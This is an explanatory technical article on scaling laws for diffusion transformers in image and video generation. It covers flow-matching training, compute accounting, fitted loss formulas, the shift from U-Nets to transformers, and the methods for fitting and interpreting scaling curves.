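# Scaling laws for diffusion transformers in image and video generation, and whether the gains are saturating

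## What a diffusion transformer is and what a scaling law predicts

A diffusion transformer is a neural network that generates images or video by removing noise. William Peebles and Saining Xie designed it in a 2023 paper by combining two older ideas, the diffusion model and the transformer. A diffusion model is trained to remove noise from data. To generate something new, it starts from pure noise and removes it step by step until an image or video remains. A transformer is the network design behind large language models, and it processes its input as a sequence of small units called tokens. According to *From U-Nets to DiTs*, a history of these architectures from ICLR Blogposts, the diffusion transformer is now the mainstream choice for large image generators.

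Diffusion transformers are appealing partly because their improvement is predictable. As a network grows and trains on more data with more computation, its training error falls along a smooth curve that can be described by a short formula, called a scaling law. Laboratories fit this formula to small runs and use it to plan large ones that they can afford only once. It is harder to predict whether scaling will keep producing worthwhile gains, partly because people use "saturating" to mean several different things.

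### One image through the system

*ABRA* (Chickering, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained a family of text-to-image models at Luma AI on images of 512 by 512 pixels, and its set-up is typical enough to use as an example.

Working on raw pixels would take a lot of computation, so a separate network, the autoencoder, first compresses the picture. It shrinks each side eightfold, leaving a 64 by 64 grid of cells that each hold a short list of numbers. This compressed image is called the latent. The autoencoder is frozen, meaning it was trained beforehand and no longer changes, so the transformer cannot restore any detail that the autoencoder is unable to reproduce. Chickering and colleagues then combine each two-by-two block of cells into one visual token. This gives a 32 by 32 grid of 1,024 tokens, each covering 16 by 16 pixels of the original picture.

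Next comes the noise. For each training example the program draws a random noise pattern in the shape of the latent and a random number $t$ between 0 and 1, and blends image and noise in that proportion. The transformer receives the blend, the value of $t$ and an encoded caption. Its output is a velocity: the direction and speed at which the blend changes as $t$ rises. Training adjusts the network to shrink the squared error of that prediction:

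$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\varepsilon,t}\,\big\| v_\theta(x_t,t,c)-(\varepsilon-x)\big\|^2,\qquad x_t=(1-t)\,x+t\,\varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the clean latent, $\varepsilon$ is the noise, and $x_t$ is the blend of the two, which is pure image at $t=0$ and pure noise at $t=1$. The transformer is $v_\theta$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $c$ is the caption. The target is $\varepsilon-x$ because that is the derivative of $x_t$ with respect to $t$. The squared double bars add up the squared errors over all the numbers in the latent (papers usually divide by how many there are), and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images, noise patterns and values of $t$. The result is the loss, which the scaling laws below describe. Papers differ on which way time runs. *Chimera* (Ge, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an Adobe study that covers video as well as images, puts noise at $t=0$ and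 the image at $t=1$, which changes only the sign of the target.

This kind of training is called flow matching. *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* (Lipman, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes the general method, which is to choose a path between noise and data and train a network to predict the velocity along it. The noising schedules of earlier diffusion models are special cases. Many papers use the term "rectified flow" instead, and *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, explains that both methods fit a velocity by regression but assume different paths. It is still fair to call the whole family "diffusion", because predictions of the noise, the clean image and the velocity can be converted into one another, as *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) shows.

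To generate an image, the sampler follows the path backwards, starting from random noise at $t=1$. It runs the transformer to get a velocity, takes a small step against it, and repeats. Chickering and colleagues take 50 steps. The autoencoder then turns the finished latent into pixels. A single large step would produce a blur, because the input at $t=1$ holds no trace of any image and the best possible prediction leads towards the average of all images that fit the caption. Each small step adds a little more of the image to the mix, so later predictions can be more specific.

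During training, the caption is also left out for one example in ten. This allows classifier-free guidance, in which the sampler exaggerates the difference between the network's predictions with and without the caption. Guidance makes images follow the prompt more closely, but it also shifts the usual quality scores, so two laboratories can report different scores for the same network. Ge and colleagues give this as a reason to study scaling through the loss, which does not depend on the sampling method.

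### Tokens and computation

A video goes through the same steps, except that the autoencoder also compresses time. The one Ge and colleagues use shrinks height and width eightfold and time fourfold, turning a clip of $4k+1$ frames into $k+1$ latent frames. A still image is a clip with $k=0$. Their training clips have 81 frames (about five seconds at 16 frames per second), which become 21 latent frames. With the same two-by-two patches, a clip becomes 21 × 1,024 = 21,504 tokens at 512 by 512 pixels and 75,600 tokens at 1280 by 720.

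Much of a transformer's computation is a fixed amount per token, and that part grows 21-fold from the still to the small clip. Self-attention grows faster because every token exchanges information with every other token, so its computation increases with the square of their number. The small clip has 441 times as many pairs of tokens as the still, and the 720-line clip has about 5,450 times as many. Videos longer than five seconds would need even more computation at the same resolution.

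Researchers count training cost in FLOPs, single additions or multiplications of numbers. A rule of thumb from language modelling gives the total as

$$C = 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of tokens the network processes in training, and $C$ the training compute. The six has a simple origin. On the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations; the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs twice as much again. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked the rule against a full count for language models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the two agreed to within about ten percent.

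For example, the largest ABRA model has 1.97 billion parameters and processed about 790 billion image tokens, so its training took roughly 9 × 10²¹ FLOPs. $D$ includes repeats, and that run went through its 100 million images nearly eight times. The rule leaves out the pairwise part of attention, so it undercounts compute slightly at 1,024 tokens and seriously for long clips under full attention.

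### The formula and its floor

The scaling law in widest use has three terms:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

Researchers fit the five constants $E$, $A$, $B$, $a$ and $b$ to the measured losses of many training runs. The term with $N$ is the penalty for having a finite network, and the term with $D$ is the penalty for finite training. Together, these penalties make up the reducible loss. $E$ is the irreducible loss, which would remain if both the network and the training were infinite.

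For images of 256 by 256 pixels, Ge and colleagues fitted

$$L(N,D)=0.126+\frac{5.28}{N^{0.315}}+\frac{33.8}{D^{0.336}}$$

from 36 runs of up to 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs. (Their networks activate only some of their parameters for each token, and $N$ counts the active ones.) With these exponents, every doubling of $N$ removes about a fifth of the size penalty, and every doubling of $D$ removes about a fifth of the data penalty. Putting numbers in shows what that means for a budget that grows a hundredfold at a time:

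| Compute (FLOPs) | Parameters | Tokens | Total loss | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10¹⁸ | 100 million | 10 billion | 0.157 | 0.031 |
| 6 × 10²⁰ | 1 billion | 100 billion | 0.141 | 0.015 |
| 6 × 10²² | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 0.133 | 0.007 |

The bottom row is an extrapolation to about 27 times the largest run in the fit. Each hundredfold increase cuts the reducible loss by slightly more than half, but the total loss falls by 10 percent the first time and 5 percent the second. Progress can therefore look steady or nearly exhausted depending on which loss is plotted, so a claim that loss is flattening means little unless we know whether $E$ was subtracted.

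Reducing one of the two penalties does not reduce the other. With training fixed at 100 billion tokens, even an infinitely large network would get no lower than about 0.133 under this formula. If a family of models stops improving as the models get larger, the cause may be too little training.

The floor is above zero because many different clean images could have produced the same noisy blend, and the blend does not determine which one did. The best any network can do is predict the average over the possibilities, and the remaining error is the spread around that average. At $t=0$ the input is a clean image, which carries no information about the noise, so the velocity error cannot fall below the variance of the noise, which is 1. At $t=1$ the input is pure noise, and the image is the unknown part. Chickering and colleagues found that their models were close to the floor at both ends and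 that most of the reducible loss was at the noise levels in between.

Xu and colleagues calculated this best possible loss directly, without fitting a curve. It depends on the dataset and the diffusion settings, not the network's architecture. When they subtracted it from the measured loss of models with 120 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the remaining loss followed a power law more closely than the raw loss had. They add that the best possible loss is a reference for comparison and not a training target, since a network that reached it on a finite training set might be overfitting.

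The fitted constant $E$ is less reliable. Ge and colleagues define it as the best possible loss, yet they get almost the same value for video (0.124) as for images (0.126) and suggest that the shared network and autoencoder explain the match. If $E$ depended only on the data and the objective, the network should not affect it. It seems safer to read $E$ as the level at which one model family's fitted curve flattens out. Even that level can be hard to estimate. When Chickering and colleagues tried the three-term formula on their own runs, the data did not determine its constants, and they reported no result from it.

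### Where the laws came from

Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed in 2020 that a language model's loss falls as a power law in model size, training data and compute. Based on these curves, they suggested that a laboratory with ten times the compute should make its model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. The field followed this advice, and models grew much faster than their training sets.

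Hoffmann and colleagues overturned the advice two years later. They trained more than 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. The two groups disagreed partly because of the learning rate, which controls the size of the adjustments a network makes at each step and normally shrinks towards the end of training. Kaplan's group had used one schedule length for every model. On the same amount of data, the loss partway through a long schedule is higher than the loss at the end of a short one, so training on less data looked less effective than it was.

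The equal split also follows from the formula. Holding $6ND$ fixed and minimising $L$ makes the best $N$ proportional to $C^{b/(a+b)}$ and the best $D$ proportional to $C^{a/(a+b)}$. When $a$ and $b$ are close, both grow roughly as the square root of compute. To test the result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, a model of 280 billion parameters trained with the same compute.

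That ratio, roughly 20 tokens per parameter, became the standard rule for language models, though Hoffmann and colleagues' own estimates varied. For a model of 10 billion parameters, comparing runs at equal compute (the isoFLOP method) gave about 22 tokens per parameter, while their fitted formula gave about 41. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, later re-examined the formula's constants by partly reconstructing the original data and fitting it again. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, the rule minimises only training loss for a fixed training budget, so a developer who expects heavy use may prefer a smaller model with far more training, because it is cheaper to run.

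*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) measured scaling laws for images and video before diffusion became the dominant method. Its transformers generated both one token at a time, as language models generate text. The images were small, either 8 to 32 pixels on a side with three tokens per pixel or 64 pixels on a side and compressed, and the video clips had 16 frames and 4,096 tokens each. In every case the loss followed a power law plus a constant. The best model size for a compute budget $C$ grew roughly as $C^{0.7}$ for all kinds of data, close to the Kaplan result for language that Hoffmann and colleagues later revised.

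Henighan and colleagues called the constant the irreducible loss and the power-law part the reducible loss. In their information-theoretic interpretation, the constant estimates the entropy of the data, or its inherent unpredictability, and the reducible loss estimates how far the model's distribution is from the true one. This interpretation depends on the loss they used, which scores the probability a model assigns to each token. The flow-matching loss is a squared error whose minimum is a variance, so only the shape of the law applies directly to it.

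### Four meanings of saturation

Here saturation means that loss is falling more slowly than the fitted scaling law predicts. For example, a laboratory might fit a law on small runs, train a model with a hundred times the compute, and get a higher loss than predicted. That result is evidence of saturation only if the law can be trusted at that much more compute. For language models, *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula described the runs it was fitted on well but predicted larger ones less and less accurately as the gap in compute widened. A higher loss than predicted may therefore be due to the formula as much as to the models.

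The loss can also follow the law exactly and still hardly fall, because little besides $E$ is left. This is saturation in the sense of approaching the floor $E$, and the table above shows it beginning. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) points out that any law with an irreducible term flattens in this way. The last small reductions in loss may still be useful. When Henighan and colleagues retrained their image generators to classify photographs, classification kept improving with model size even after the generative loss had levelled off.

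Benchmarks saturate for a different reason, which is that models get close to the maximum score. Suppose a test checks only whether a picture contains the two objects named in its prompt. Once nearly every picture passes, a new model with better lighting, better hands and more legible lettering scores the same as the old one. This plateau reflects the limit of the test and doesn't show whether the loss is still falling.

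Finally, a particular ability can stop improving while the loss still falls. The loss is an average over every patch of every image at every noise level, so a skill that affects only a tiny share of that average, such as drawing the requested number of apples or making a dropped ball bounce plausibly, could stall without visibly changing the loss curve. The loss also improves unevenly across noise levels. When Chickering and colleagues split the noise range into ten bands, each band followed its own scaling law, and the exponents differed between bands.

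## Why image and video labs moved from U-Nets to transformers

Until 2023, almost every diffusion model removed noise with a U-Net. This network consists mainly of convolutions, small filters that slide across an image and compute each output value from a small neighbourhood of inputs. The first half of the network shrinks the noisy image to a coarser grid in stages. At each stage, every cell summarises a larger area of the image and usually holds more values (channels). The second half enlarges the grid to its original size. Because shrinking loses fine detail, skip connections copy the output of each stage in the first half to the matching stage in the second.

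Jonathan Ho and colleagues brought the U-Net to diffusion in 2020. According to Peebles and Xie's *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022), which introduced the diffusion transformer, Ho's team took the U-Net from an earlier image generator with few changes, and later teams mostly kept its overall design. The U-Net's convolutions suit images because neighbouring pixels are usually related, and the network does not have to learn this from scratch.

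Making a U-Net bigger takes many separate decisions: how many stages to have, how many channels to start with and how fast they grow, how many convolutional blocks to put in each stage, and where to add attention. The open image generator Stable Diffusion changed several of these between versions. Stable Diffusion 2 has 0.87 billion parameters and one transformer block at each of three resolutions. Its successor, SDXL, starts with the same 320 channels but drops a stage and moves attention to the coarser grids, with no transformer blocks at full resolution, two at half and ten at a quarter.

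*On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation* (Li, Zou and colleagues at Amazon, 2024) tested the obvious alternative, a wider U-Net, by increasing Stable Diffusion 2 from 320 to 512 channels. The widened network, with 2.2 billion parameters, followed prompts better than the original after the same number of training steps but improved more slowly per unit of compute. The SDXL layout, with 2.4 billion parameters, reached a given level of prompt-following in a third as many steps as the widened network. Attention layers took 39 percent of the computation in Stable Diffusion 2 and 64 percent in SDXL, so most of the better U-Net's compute already went to the kind of operation a transformer uses.

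### Inside the diffusion transformer

Peebles and Xie removed the stages. Their network divides the latent into square patches and turns each patch into a token, a vector whose length is the network's width. A 256 by 256 pixel picture becomes a latent of 32 by 32 cells, which gives 256 tokens with patches two cells wide, 64 with patches four wide, and 16 with patches eight wide. Each token also receives a code for its position. Every block then processes the same number of tokens at the same width.

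A transformer block has two parts, self-attention and a feed-forward network that transforms each token separately. Each part adds its output to its input, so the block adjusts the tokens without replacing them.

The network also needs to know how noisy its input is and what to draw. The usual place to put this information is layer normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers in each token to a mean of zero and a variance of one, then multiplies and shifts them by learned amounts. In an ordinary transformer those amounts stay fixed after training. In a diffusion transformer they depend on the noise level $t$ and the class label $c$:

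$$h \;\leftarrow\; h+\alpha(t,c)\odot F\big(\gamma(t,c)\odot \mathrm{LN}(h)+\beta(t,c)\big)$$

Here $h$ is a token, $\mathrm{LN}$ is the rescaling, $F$ is either self-attention or the feed-forward network, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A small network computes the scale $\gamma$, the shift $\beta$ and the gate $\alpha$ from the sum of two vectors, one for the noise level and one for the label. The gates start at zero, so an untrained block passes its tokens through unchanged. Peebles and Xie called this design adaLN-Zero.

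They compared adaLN-Zero with three alternatives in their largest network after 400,000 training steps. They measured Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the statistical difference between generated and real images, where lower is better. Supplying the noise level and label as two extra tokens gave an FID of 35.2. Cross-attention, a separate attention layer that passes the conditioning to the image tokens, gave 26.1 and used about 15 percent more compute. Adaptive normalisation without the gates gave 25.2, and adaLN-Zero gave 19.5.

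Adaptive normalisation applies the same scale and shift to every token. That is enough for a single label such as "husky", but not for a sentence describing several objects in different places. PixArt-α, a text-to-image model from October 2023, therefore kept adaptive normalisation for the noise level and added cross-attention to the caption in every block.

### Quality followed compute more closely than size

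To find out what made these networks better, Peebles and Xie trained all twelve combinations of four network sizes and three patch sizes on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each run used 400,000 steps of 256 images and the same training settings. The table shows each model's FID without guidance, followed in brackets by the number of operations in one forward pass, in billions (Gflops).

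| Network | Parameters | Patches 8 wide | Patches 4 wide | Patches 2 wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 33 million | 153.6 (0.4) | 100.4 (1.4) | 68.4 (6.1) |
| Base | 130 million | 122.7 (1.4) | 68.4 (5.6) | 43.5 (23.0) |
| Large | 458 million | 118.9 (5.0) | 45.6 (19.7) | 23.3 (80.7) |
| Extra large | 675 million | 106.4 (7.4) | 43.0 (29.1) | 19.5 (118.6) |

Smaller patches increase the number of tokens and the amount of computation but add hardly any parameters. The small network with the finest patches and the base network with medium ones need about the same compute to run and have the same FID, although the base network has four times as many parameters. Across all twelve models, the correlation between FID and the logarithm of forward-pass compute is about −0.93, compared with only about −0.47 for the logarithm of parameter count. Peebles and Xie concluded that compute was the critical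 ingredient.

Part of the contrast comes from the experiment's design. Changing the patch size changes compute about sixteenfold without changing the parameter count, so parameter count could not explain most of the variation. Compute does not explain all of it either, because the large network with the coarsest patches uses about as much compute as the two matched models above but has an FID of 118.9, compared with their 68.4. With only 16 tokens, each covering 64 by 64 pixels, a bigger network seems to be a poor substitute for smaller patches. The table supports the narrower claim that compute predicts FID well once the patches are reasonably small.

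Extra sampling compute did not make up for a smaller model. The large model with 1,000 sampling steps used five times as much compute per image as the extra-large model with 128 steps, but had a worse FID.

Peebles and Xie then trained the extra-large network for 7 million steps. With guidance, it reached an FID of 2.27 on 256-pixel images, against 3.60 for the best earlier diffusion model, a U-Net that used similar compute per forward pass. At 512 pixels it reached 3.04, against 3.85. Without guidance the 256-pixel score was 9.62, so the 2.27 depends heavily on guidance. Peebles and Xie did not see FID saturate, but the gains slowed. Without guidance, FID fell from 19.5 to 10.7 between 0.4 and 2.4 million steps, then by only about one more point over the next 4.6 million.

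These scores are now out of date. *DDT Decoupled Diffusion Transformer* (Wang, 2026) reports a score of 1.31 at 256 pixels. ImageNet results may also be a poor guide to text-to-image models. *DiffusionBench* trained 21 latent diffusion models on both tasks, and the methods that ranked highest on ImageNet did not tend to rank highest with text prompts.

### U-Nets and transformers under the same conditions

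Li and colleagues compared U-Nets and transformers on text-to-image generation. They trained every network with the same autoencoder, text encoder and settings, on the same 250 million image-text pairs at 256 by 256 pixels. The U-Nets ranged from 0.4 to 4.1 billion parameters, while the transformers, scaled versions of PixArt-α, ranged only from about 0.5 to 1.1 billion. The main score was TIFA, which uses a question-answering model to check whether each picture matches its prompt and has a maximum of 1.

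Among the U-Nets, layout mattered more than size. An SDXL-style network cut down to 0.42 billion parameters beat Stable Diffusion 2's network, which was twice as large. Li and colleagues traced such differences to the amount and location of cross-attention, which SDXL applies only on its coarser grids. Adding depth also used parameters more efficiently than adding width. By redistributing the transformer blocks, Li and colleagues built a U-Net that roughly matched SDXL with 45 percent fewer parameters and 28 percent less compute per pass.

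The largest U-Net, both wider and deeper than SDXL's, scored only slightly higher on TIFA. Li and colleagues took this as a limit on scaling "under metrics like TIFA", but the plateau may reflect the test rather than the models. In their fitted curve, the score rises with training compute to the power of just 0.02, so ten times the compute raises TIFA by about 5 percent.

In this comparison, a transformer with 0.95 billion parameters had a TIFA score of 0.78 after 250,000 training steps, while Stable Diffusion 2's slightly smaller U-Net had 0.80. One pass through the transformer took about 2.5 times as much compute, so the gap was larger at equal compute. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to assumptions about images that are built into a U-Net but that a transformer has to learn from data. PixArt-α's developers had found that their model tended to produce distorted pictures unless it started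 from weights already trained on ImageNet.

The transformers were simpler to enlarge, however, because it hardly mattered whether a designer added depth or width. Doubling the depth made training about 1.5 times faster, measured in steps, and so did widening the network by a third. The study leaves open whether transformers would overtake U-Nets in a larger run, since its biggest transformer was only a quarter the size of its biggest U-Net.

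Captions had as large an effect as many of the architectural changes. Li and colleagues used a captioning model to write extra descriptions, increasing the nouns per image from 7.0 to 12.8. This raised Stable Diffusion 2's TIFA from 0.810 to 0.835 without any change to the network, close to the 0.84 that SDXL's much larger network reached on the original captions. Filtering a billion images down to 250 million made the generated pictures more attractive and left TIFA about the same. With both of their datasets and the added captions, about 610 million images, SDXL's network reached a TIFA of 0.82 in 2.5 times fewer steps. A lab that changed its architecture and captions together could easily have credited the improvement to the wrong one.

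### Sora's display of scaling

In February 2024 OpenAI announced Sora, a model that could generate up to a minute of video. Its technical report, *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), described Sora as a diffusion transformer that works on patches of compressed video. Because a transformer accepts sequences of different lengths, OpenAI could train on videos and images at their original sizes and set a new video's shape by arranging noisy patches in a grid of that shape. Bill Peebles, first author on the diffusion transformer paper, helped develop Sora.

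OpenAI supported its claim that diffusion transformers scale well for video with clips generated at increasing amounts of training compute. All the clips used the same prompt and the same random starting noise, which removes one source of chance variation between them. Factorial Funds' *Under The Hood*, an analysis of how Sora works, labels them as base compute, 4 times base and 32 times base. The clips clearly improve as compute increases.

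The clips show that a video diffusion transformer kept improving over a 32-fold range of compute, at least on this prompt, which OpenAI chose. They can't show how fast it improved, because three points without a measured loss are compatible with both a steady power law and a curve about to flatten. OpenAI published no parameter count, dataset size or compute figure. Its phrase "as training progresses" suggests that the clips come from one model at different stages of training, in which case they provide no evidence about larger models. The comparison also didn't include a U-Net, which would presumably have looked better too after 32 times the training.

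Two of the developers, Tim Brooks and Peebles, called Sora "the GPT-1 of video", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora is the GPT-1 of video*. OpenAI presented continued scaling as a promising path to simulators of the physical world. *Generated Video Gets Real(er)* concluded more modestly that diffusion transformers work well for video, which is about as much as the published evidence showed.

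### From half a billion parameters to 32 billion

The switch was under way before Sora. In ICLR Blogposts' chronology, the first transformer is PixArt-α, from October 2023, and the last U-Net is Stable Cascade, from the same month as the Sora report. Lumina-T2I followed in April 2024 and built directly on Sora's example, although its developers had to work out the details that OpenAI had withheld. The table lists some of the main releases, counting only the denoising network.

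| Date | Model | Output | Network | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Images | U-Net | 0.87 billion |
| June 2023 | SDXL | Images | U-Net | 2.6 billion |
| October 2023 | PixArt-α | Images | Transformer | 0.61 billion |
| December 2023 | Kandinsky 3 | Images | U-Net | 3.1 billion |
| June 2024 | Stable Diffusion 3 | Images | Transformer | 2.0 billion |
| August 2024 | FLUX.1 dev | Images | Transformer | 11.9 billion |
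| December 2024 | HunyuanVideo | Video | Transformer | 13 billion |
| August 2025 | Qwen-Image | Images | Transformer | 20.4 billion |
| November 2025 | FLUX.2 dev | Images | Transformer | 32 billion |
| July 2026 | FLUX 3 | Images, video, audio | Transformer | Undisclosed |
| October 2026 | Kandinsky S2V 1.0 | Talking avatars | Transformer | 21.4 billion |

The size of the FLUX.2 model comes from its code repository, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2*, and the date comes from the encyclopedia entry *Flux (text-to-image model)*. Model size grew unevenly. Nvidia's SANA, released in January 2025, had 0.59 billion parameters, and according to ICLR Blogposts, smaller models with better data and training often beat larger ones.

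For video, *Vorch-Human* (2026) traces a line from Latte, an early text-to-video diffusion transformer, through CogVideoX to HunyuanVideo, Wan and Seedance. Commercial developers now disclose technical details less consistently. Hugging Face's *FLUX 3 Model Overview* identifies FLUX 3 as a diffusion transformer trained with flow matching but gives no parameter count. In *FLUX 3 Video, Part 1* (2026), Black Forest Labs describes clips of up to 20 seconds with sound but does not discuss the network's size.

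The 2022 design is still recognisable in the models whose makers publish details. *Kandinsky S2V 1.0* (2026) describes a speech-driven video generator that uses adaLN-Zero. The smaller version has 2.3 billion parameters and 32 visual blocks of width 1,792, while the larger has 21.4 billion parameters and 60 blocks of width 4,096. In both, the feed-forward layer is four times as wide as the block. Most of the ninefold increase in parameters comes from widening the same block and stacking more copies of it.

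### Why the switch happened

Labs are usually said to have switched because transformers scale better, but there is little direct evidence for this. *OmniNFT* (2026) gives this explanation for video, and ICLR Blogposts describes U-Nets as reaching a ceiling at around the size of SDXL. Peebles and Xie's correlation between compute and image quality comes from transformers alone. Their comparison with U-Nets used other teams' published models and matched compute per forward pass, not training compute. Li and colleagues did control the training, and the U-Net performed better. Settling the question would require loss curves for both architectures, trained on the same data over a wide range of compute, which neither study provides.

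U-Nets also stayed competitive where researchers kept working on them. ICLR Blogposts lists an FID of 1.48 on ImageNet at 512 pixels for Simpler Diffusion, a recent U-Net-family model that works directly on pixels. That is half the original diffusion transformer's score and not far from the 1.28 that Wang reports for a modern one. The supposed ceiling on U-Net performance may be partly due to researchers no longer trying to improve the architecture.

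A second explanation is that transformers let image laboratories borrow from language models. Peebles and Xie argued in 2022 that diffusion models could inherit training recipes from other fields, and developers have since cited this benefit in explaining their own choices. *HunyuanVideo* (2024), Tencent's account of its video model, justifies full attention across space and time partly because it can use acceleration methods built for language models. ICLR Blogposts calls it a "hardware lottery" when a design succeeds because it fits the chips and software of its day. That fit is still a real advantage, because laboratories pay for chip time and a network that keeps its chips busier can train for longer on the same budget, even if it learns no more from each operation.

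Video was another reason to switch to transformers. Earlier video systems typically added modules for handling time to an image U-Net. A transformer can treat a longer clip as a longer sequence, which can also include other kinds of data. Stable Diffusion 3 processes text and image tokens together. HunyuanVideo handles images and video in one network and, in its later blocks, places text tokens in the same sequence as video tokens. However, the computation required for attention grows steeply with clip length.

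For video, this flexibility and the borrowed software seem enough to explain the change. For still images, the case for transformers rests more on convenience than on any measured advantage per unit of compute. It is fair to say that transformers scale better if that means a team can enlarge a working model without redesigning it. This also helps labs predict how larger models will perform. A small diffusion transformer is close to a shrunken copy of a large one, so a curve fitted to small models has a reasonable chance of describing bigger ones. With a U-Net, a lab would first have to decide which of many possible shapes counts as the same model made larger.

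## How a scaling law for a diffusion model is fitted

To fit a scaling law, researchers first build a family of networks that differ in size but share a design, so that the fitted curve doesn't mix the effects of size and design. The ABRA family has six networks, from 60 million to 2 billion parameters. Chickering and colleagues enlarged them by widening the blocks from 384 to 1,792 numbers per token and increasing the number of blocks from 19 to 33. Ge and colleagues trained 29 sizes for their image law, all with the same patch size and mix of attention layers.

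Both groups then trained each network and logged its loss throughout, holding the learning rate constant after a short warm-up. A checkpoint from the middle of a long run is therefore comparable to the end of a shorter one, so one run supplies measurements for many values of $D$ without the mismatched schedules that skewed the results of Kaplan's group. But production runs usually lower the learning rate at the end, which reduces the loss further, and a law fitted this way doesn't include that gain.

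The remaining step is to find the best model size for each compute budget. Hoffmann and colleagues did this in three ways for language models, and diffusion researchers have adopted all three.

### Envelope, isoFLOP profiles and surface fit

The lower envelope is the simplest estimator. Researchers plot each run's loss against the compute it has used so far. Small networks improve quickly and then level off, while large ones improve more slowly at first but reach a lower loss, so the curves cross. The lowest curve at each compute level shows the best model size for that amount of compute. This method uses only the lowest-loss checkpoints, and when a family has few sizes, the estimated best size jumps from one to the next.

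An isoFLOP profile compares all the sizes at one fixed budget. Suppose the budget is 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Since $C=6ND$, parameters times tokens must equal 10¹⁹, and a larger model gets fewer tokens. The losses below are invented:

| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62.5 million | 160 billion | 2,560 | 0.1553 |
| 125 million | 80 billion | 640 | 0.1517 |
| 250 million | 40 billion | 160 | 0.1501 |
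| 500 million | 20 billion | 40 | 0.1505 |
| 1 billion | 10 billion | 10 | 0.1529 |

The smallest model has too little capacity and the largest has seen too little data. If $x$ counts doublings from 250 million parameters, the five losses lie on the parabola

$$L=0.1501-0.0006\,x+0.0010\,x^2$$

The curve's lowest point is at $x=0.3$, which corresponds to 308 million parameters and about 32 billion tokens. Repeating the fit at other compute budgets gives the best model size for each. The scaling exponent is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithm of best size against the logarithm of compute. If the best size at a hundred times the compute were 3.08 billion parameters, a tenfold increase, the exponent would be 0.5.

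The surface fit uses all the measurements together to estimate the five constants of the three-term formula, which then give the best size for any budget. Ge and colleagues fitted 696 points from their 36 image runs. They started the search from 4,500 guesses because a single search can settle on a poor solution, and they used the Huber loss, an error measure that limits the influence of occasional spikes. When they left out one model at a time and predicted its losses from the rest, the median error was 0.22 percent.

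Language-model researchers have often preferred isoFLOP profiles because fitting parabolas is easy and seems stable. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, compared parabola fits with surface fits on simulated losses for which they knew the right answer. Even under conditions that suited the parabolas, the exponents from parabola fits had about eight times the variance of those from surface fits. When surface fits fail, it is mainly because very different values of $A$ and $B$ can match the data almost equally well, which makes the best fit hard to find. But for any given $a$ and $b$, linear regression gives the best $E$, $A$ and $B$, so a program has to search only over $a$ and $b$.

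Better software cannot replace missing data, however, which may be why the surface fit failed for ABRA, a family of only six sizes.

Agreement between estimation methods is only partly reassuring, because the methods in each study were applied to the same runs and so share the same measurement errors. Ge and colleagues' three methods gave image exponents between 0.48 and 0.52. For ABRA, every method that gave a usable answer put the best ratio between 183 and 202 tokens per parameter. But Chickering and colleagues estimate that noise in the evaluation alone gives that ratio a 68 percent range of 180 to 270, several times wider than the spread between methods.

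### Why the loss is so noisy

Small errors in the measured loss can noticeably change the estimated best model size because the curves are shallow. If the billion-parameter model in the example had a measured loss of 0.1509 instead of 0.1529, an error of just over one percent, the estimate would move from 308 million to 406 million parameters.

Diffusion training produces much larger fluctuations than that. Noise levels are drawn at random and some are far harder than others, so a batch with many hard ones has a high loss even if the network has not changed. In ABRA's 250-million-parameter run, the variation from batch to batch was four to seven times the improvement in reducible loss over 10,000 steps.

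Chickering and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. First, they evaluated a running average of the network's weights instead of the latest weights. At each step the average keeps 99.99 percent of its old value and takes 0.01 percent from the current weights, so it reflects roughly the last 10,000 steps and smooths out the jitter of individual updates. Second, they measured the averaged network's loss on 100,000 samples. Training batches held 512 images, so if the samples are independent, the random error in the mean loss is about 14 times smaller than it would be for a single batch.

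Fitting the raw training loss instead moved ABRA's estimated best ratio from 199 to 227 tokens per parameter, a bigger change than from any other variation in the procedure. Ge and colleagues did fit the training loss, after removing spikes. None of their runs repeated data, so the training loss also measured performance on unseen images. ABRA's larger models trained on the same images more than once, so they needed a separate evaluation set.

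### Which losses can be compared

At 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, ABRA's fitted loss is about 0.62 and Ge and colleagues' formula gives about 0.14. Both are velocity errors, but the difference doesn't show that one model is better, because the two groups used different autoencoders, resolutions and distributions of noise levels, and each of these changes the loss on its own.

The loss also depends on the prediction target. Rearranging the blend from the first section gives $x=x_t-tv$ and $\varepsilon=x_t+(1-t)v$, where $v$ is the velocity. An error in the velocity is therefore multiplied by $t$ in the implied clean image and by $1-t$ in the implied noise. At $t=0.1$, a squared velocity error of 1 corresponds to 0.01 for the image and 0.81 for the noise, even though the network and input are the same. Xu and colleagues converted every model to one common target at each noise level before comparing them.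 This conversion can't be made from an average over all noise levels.

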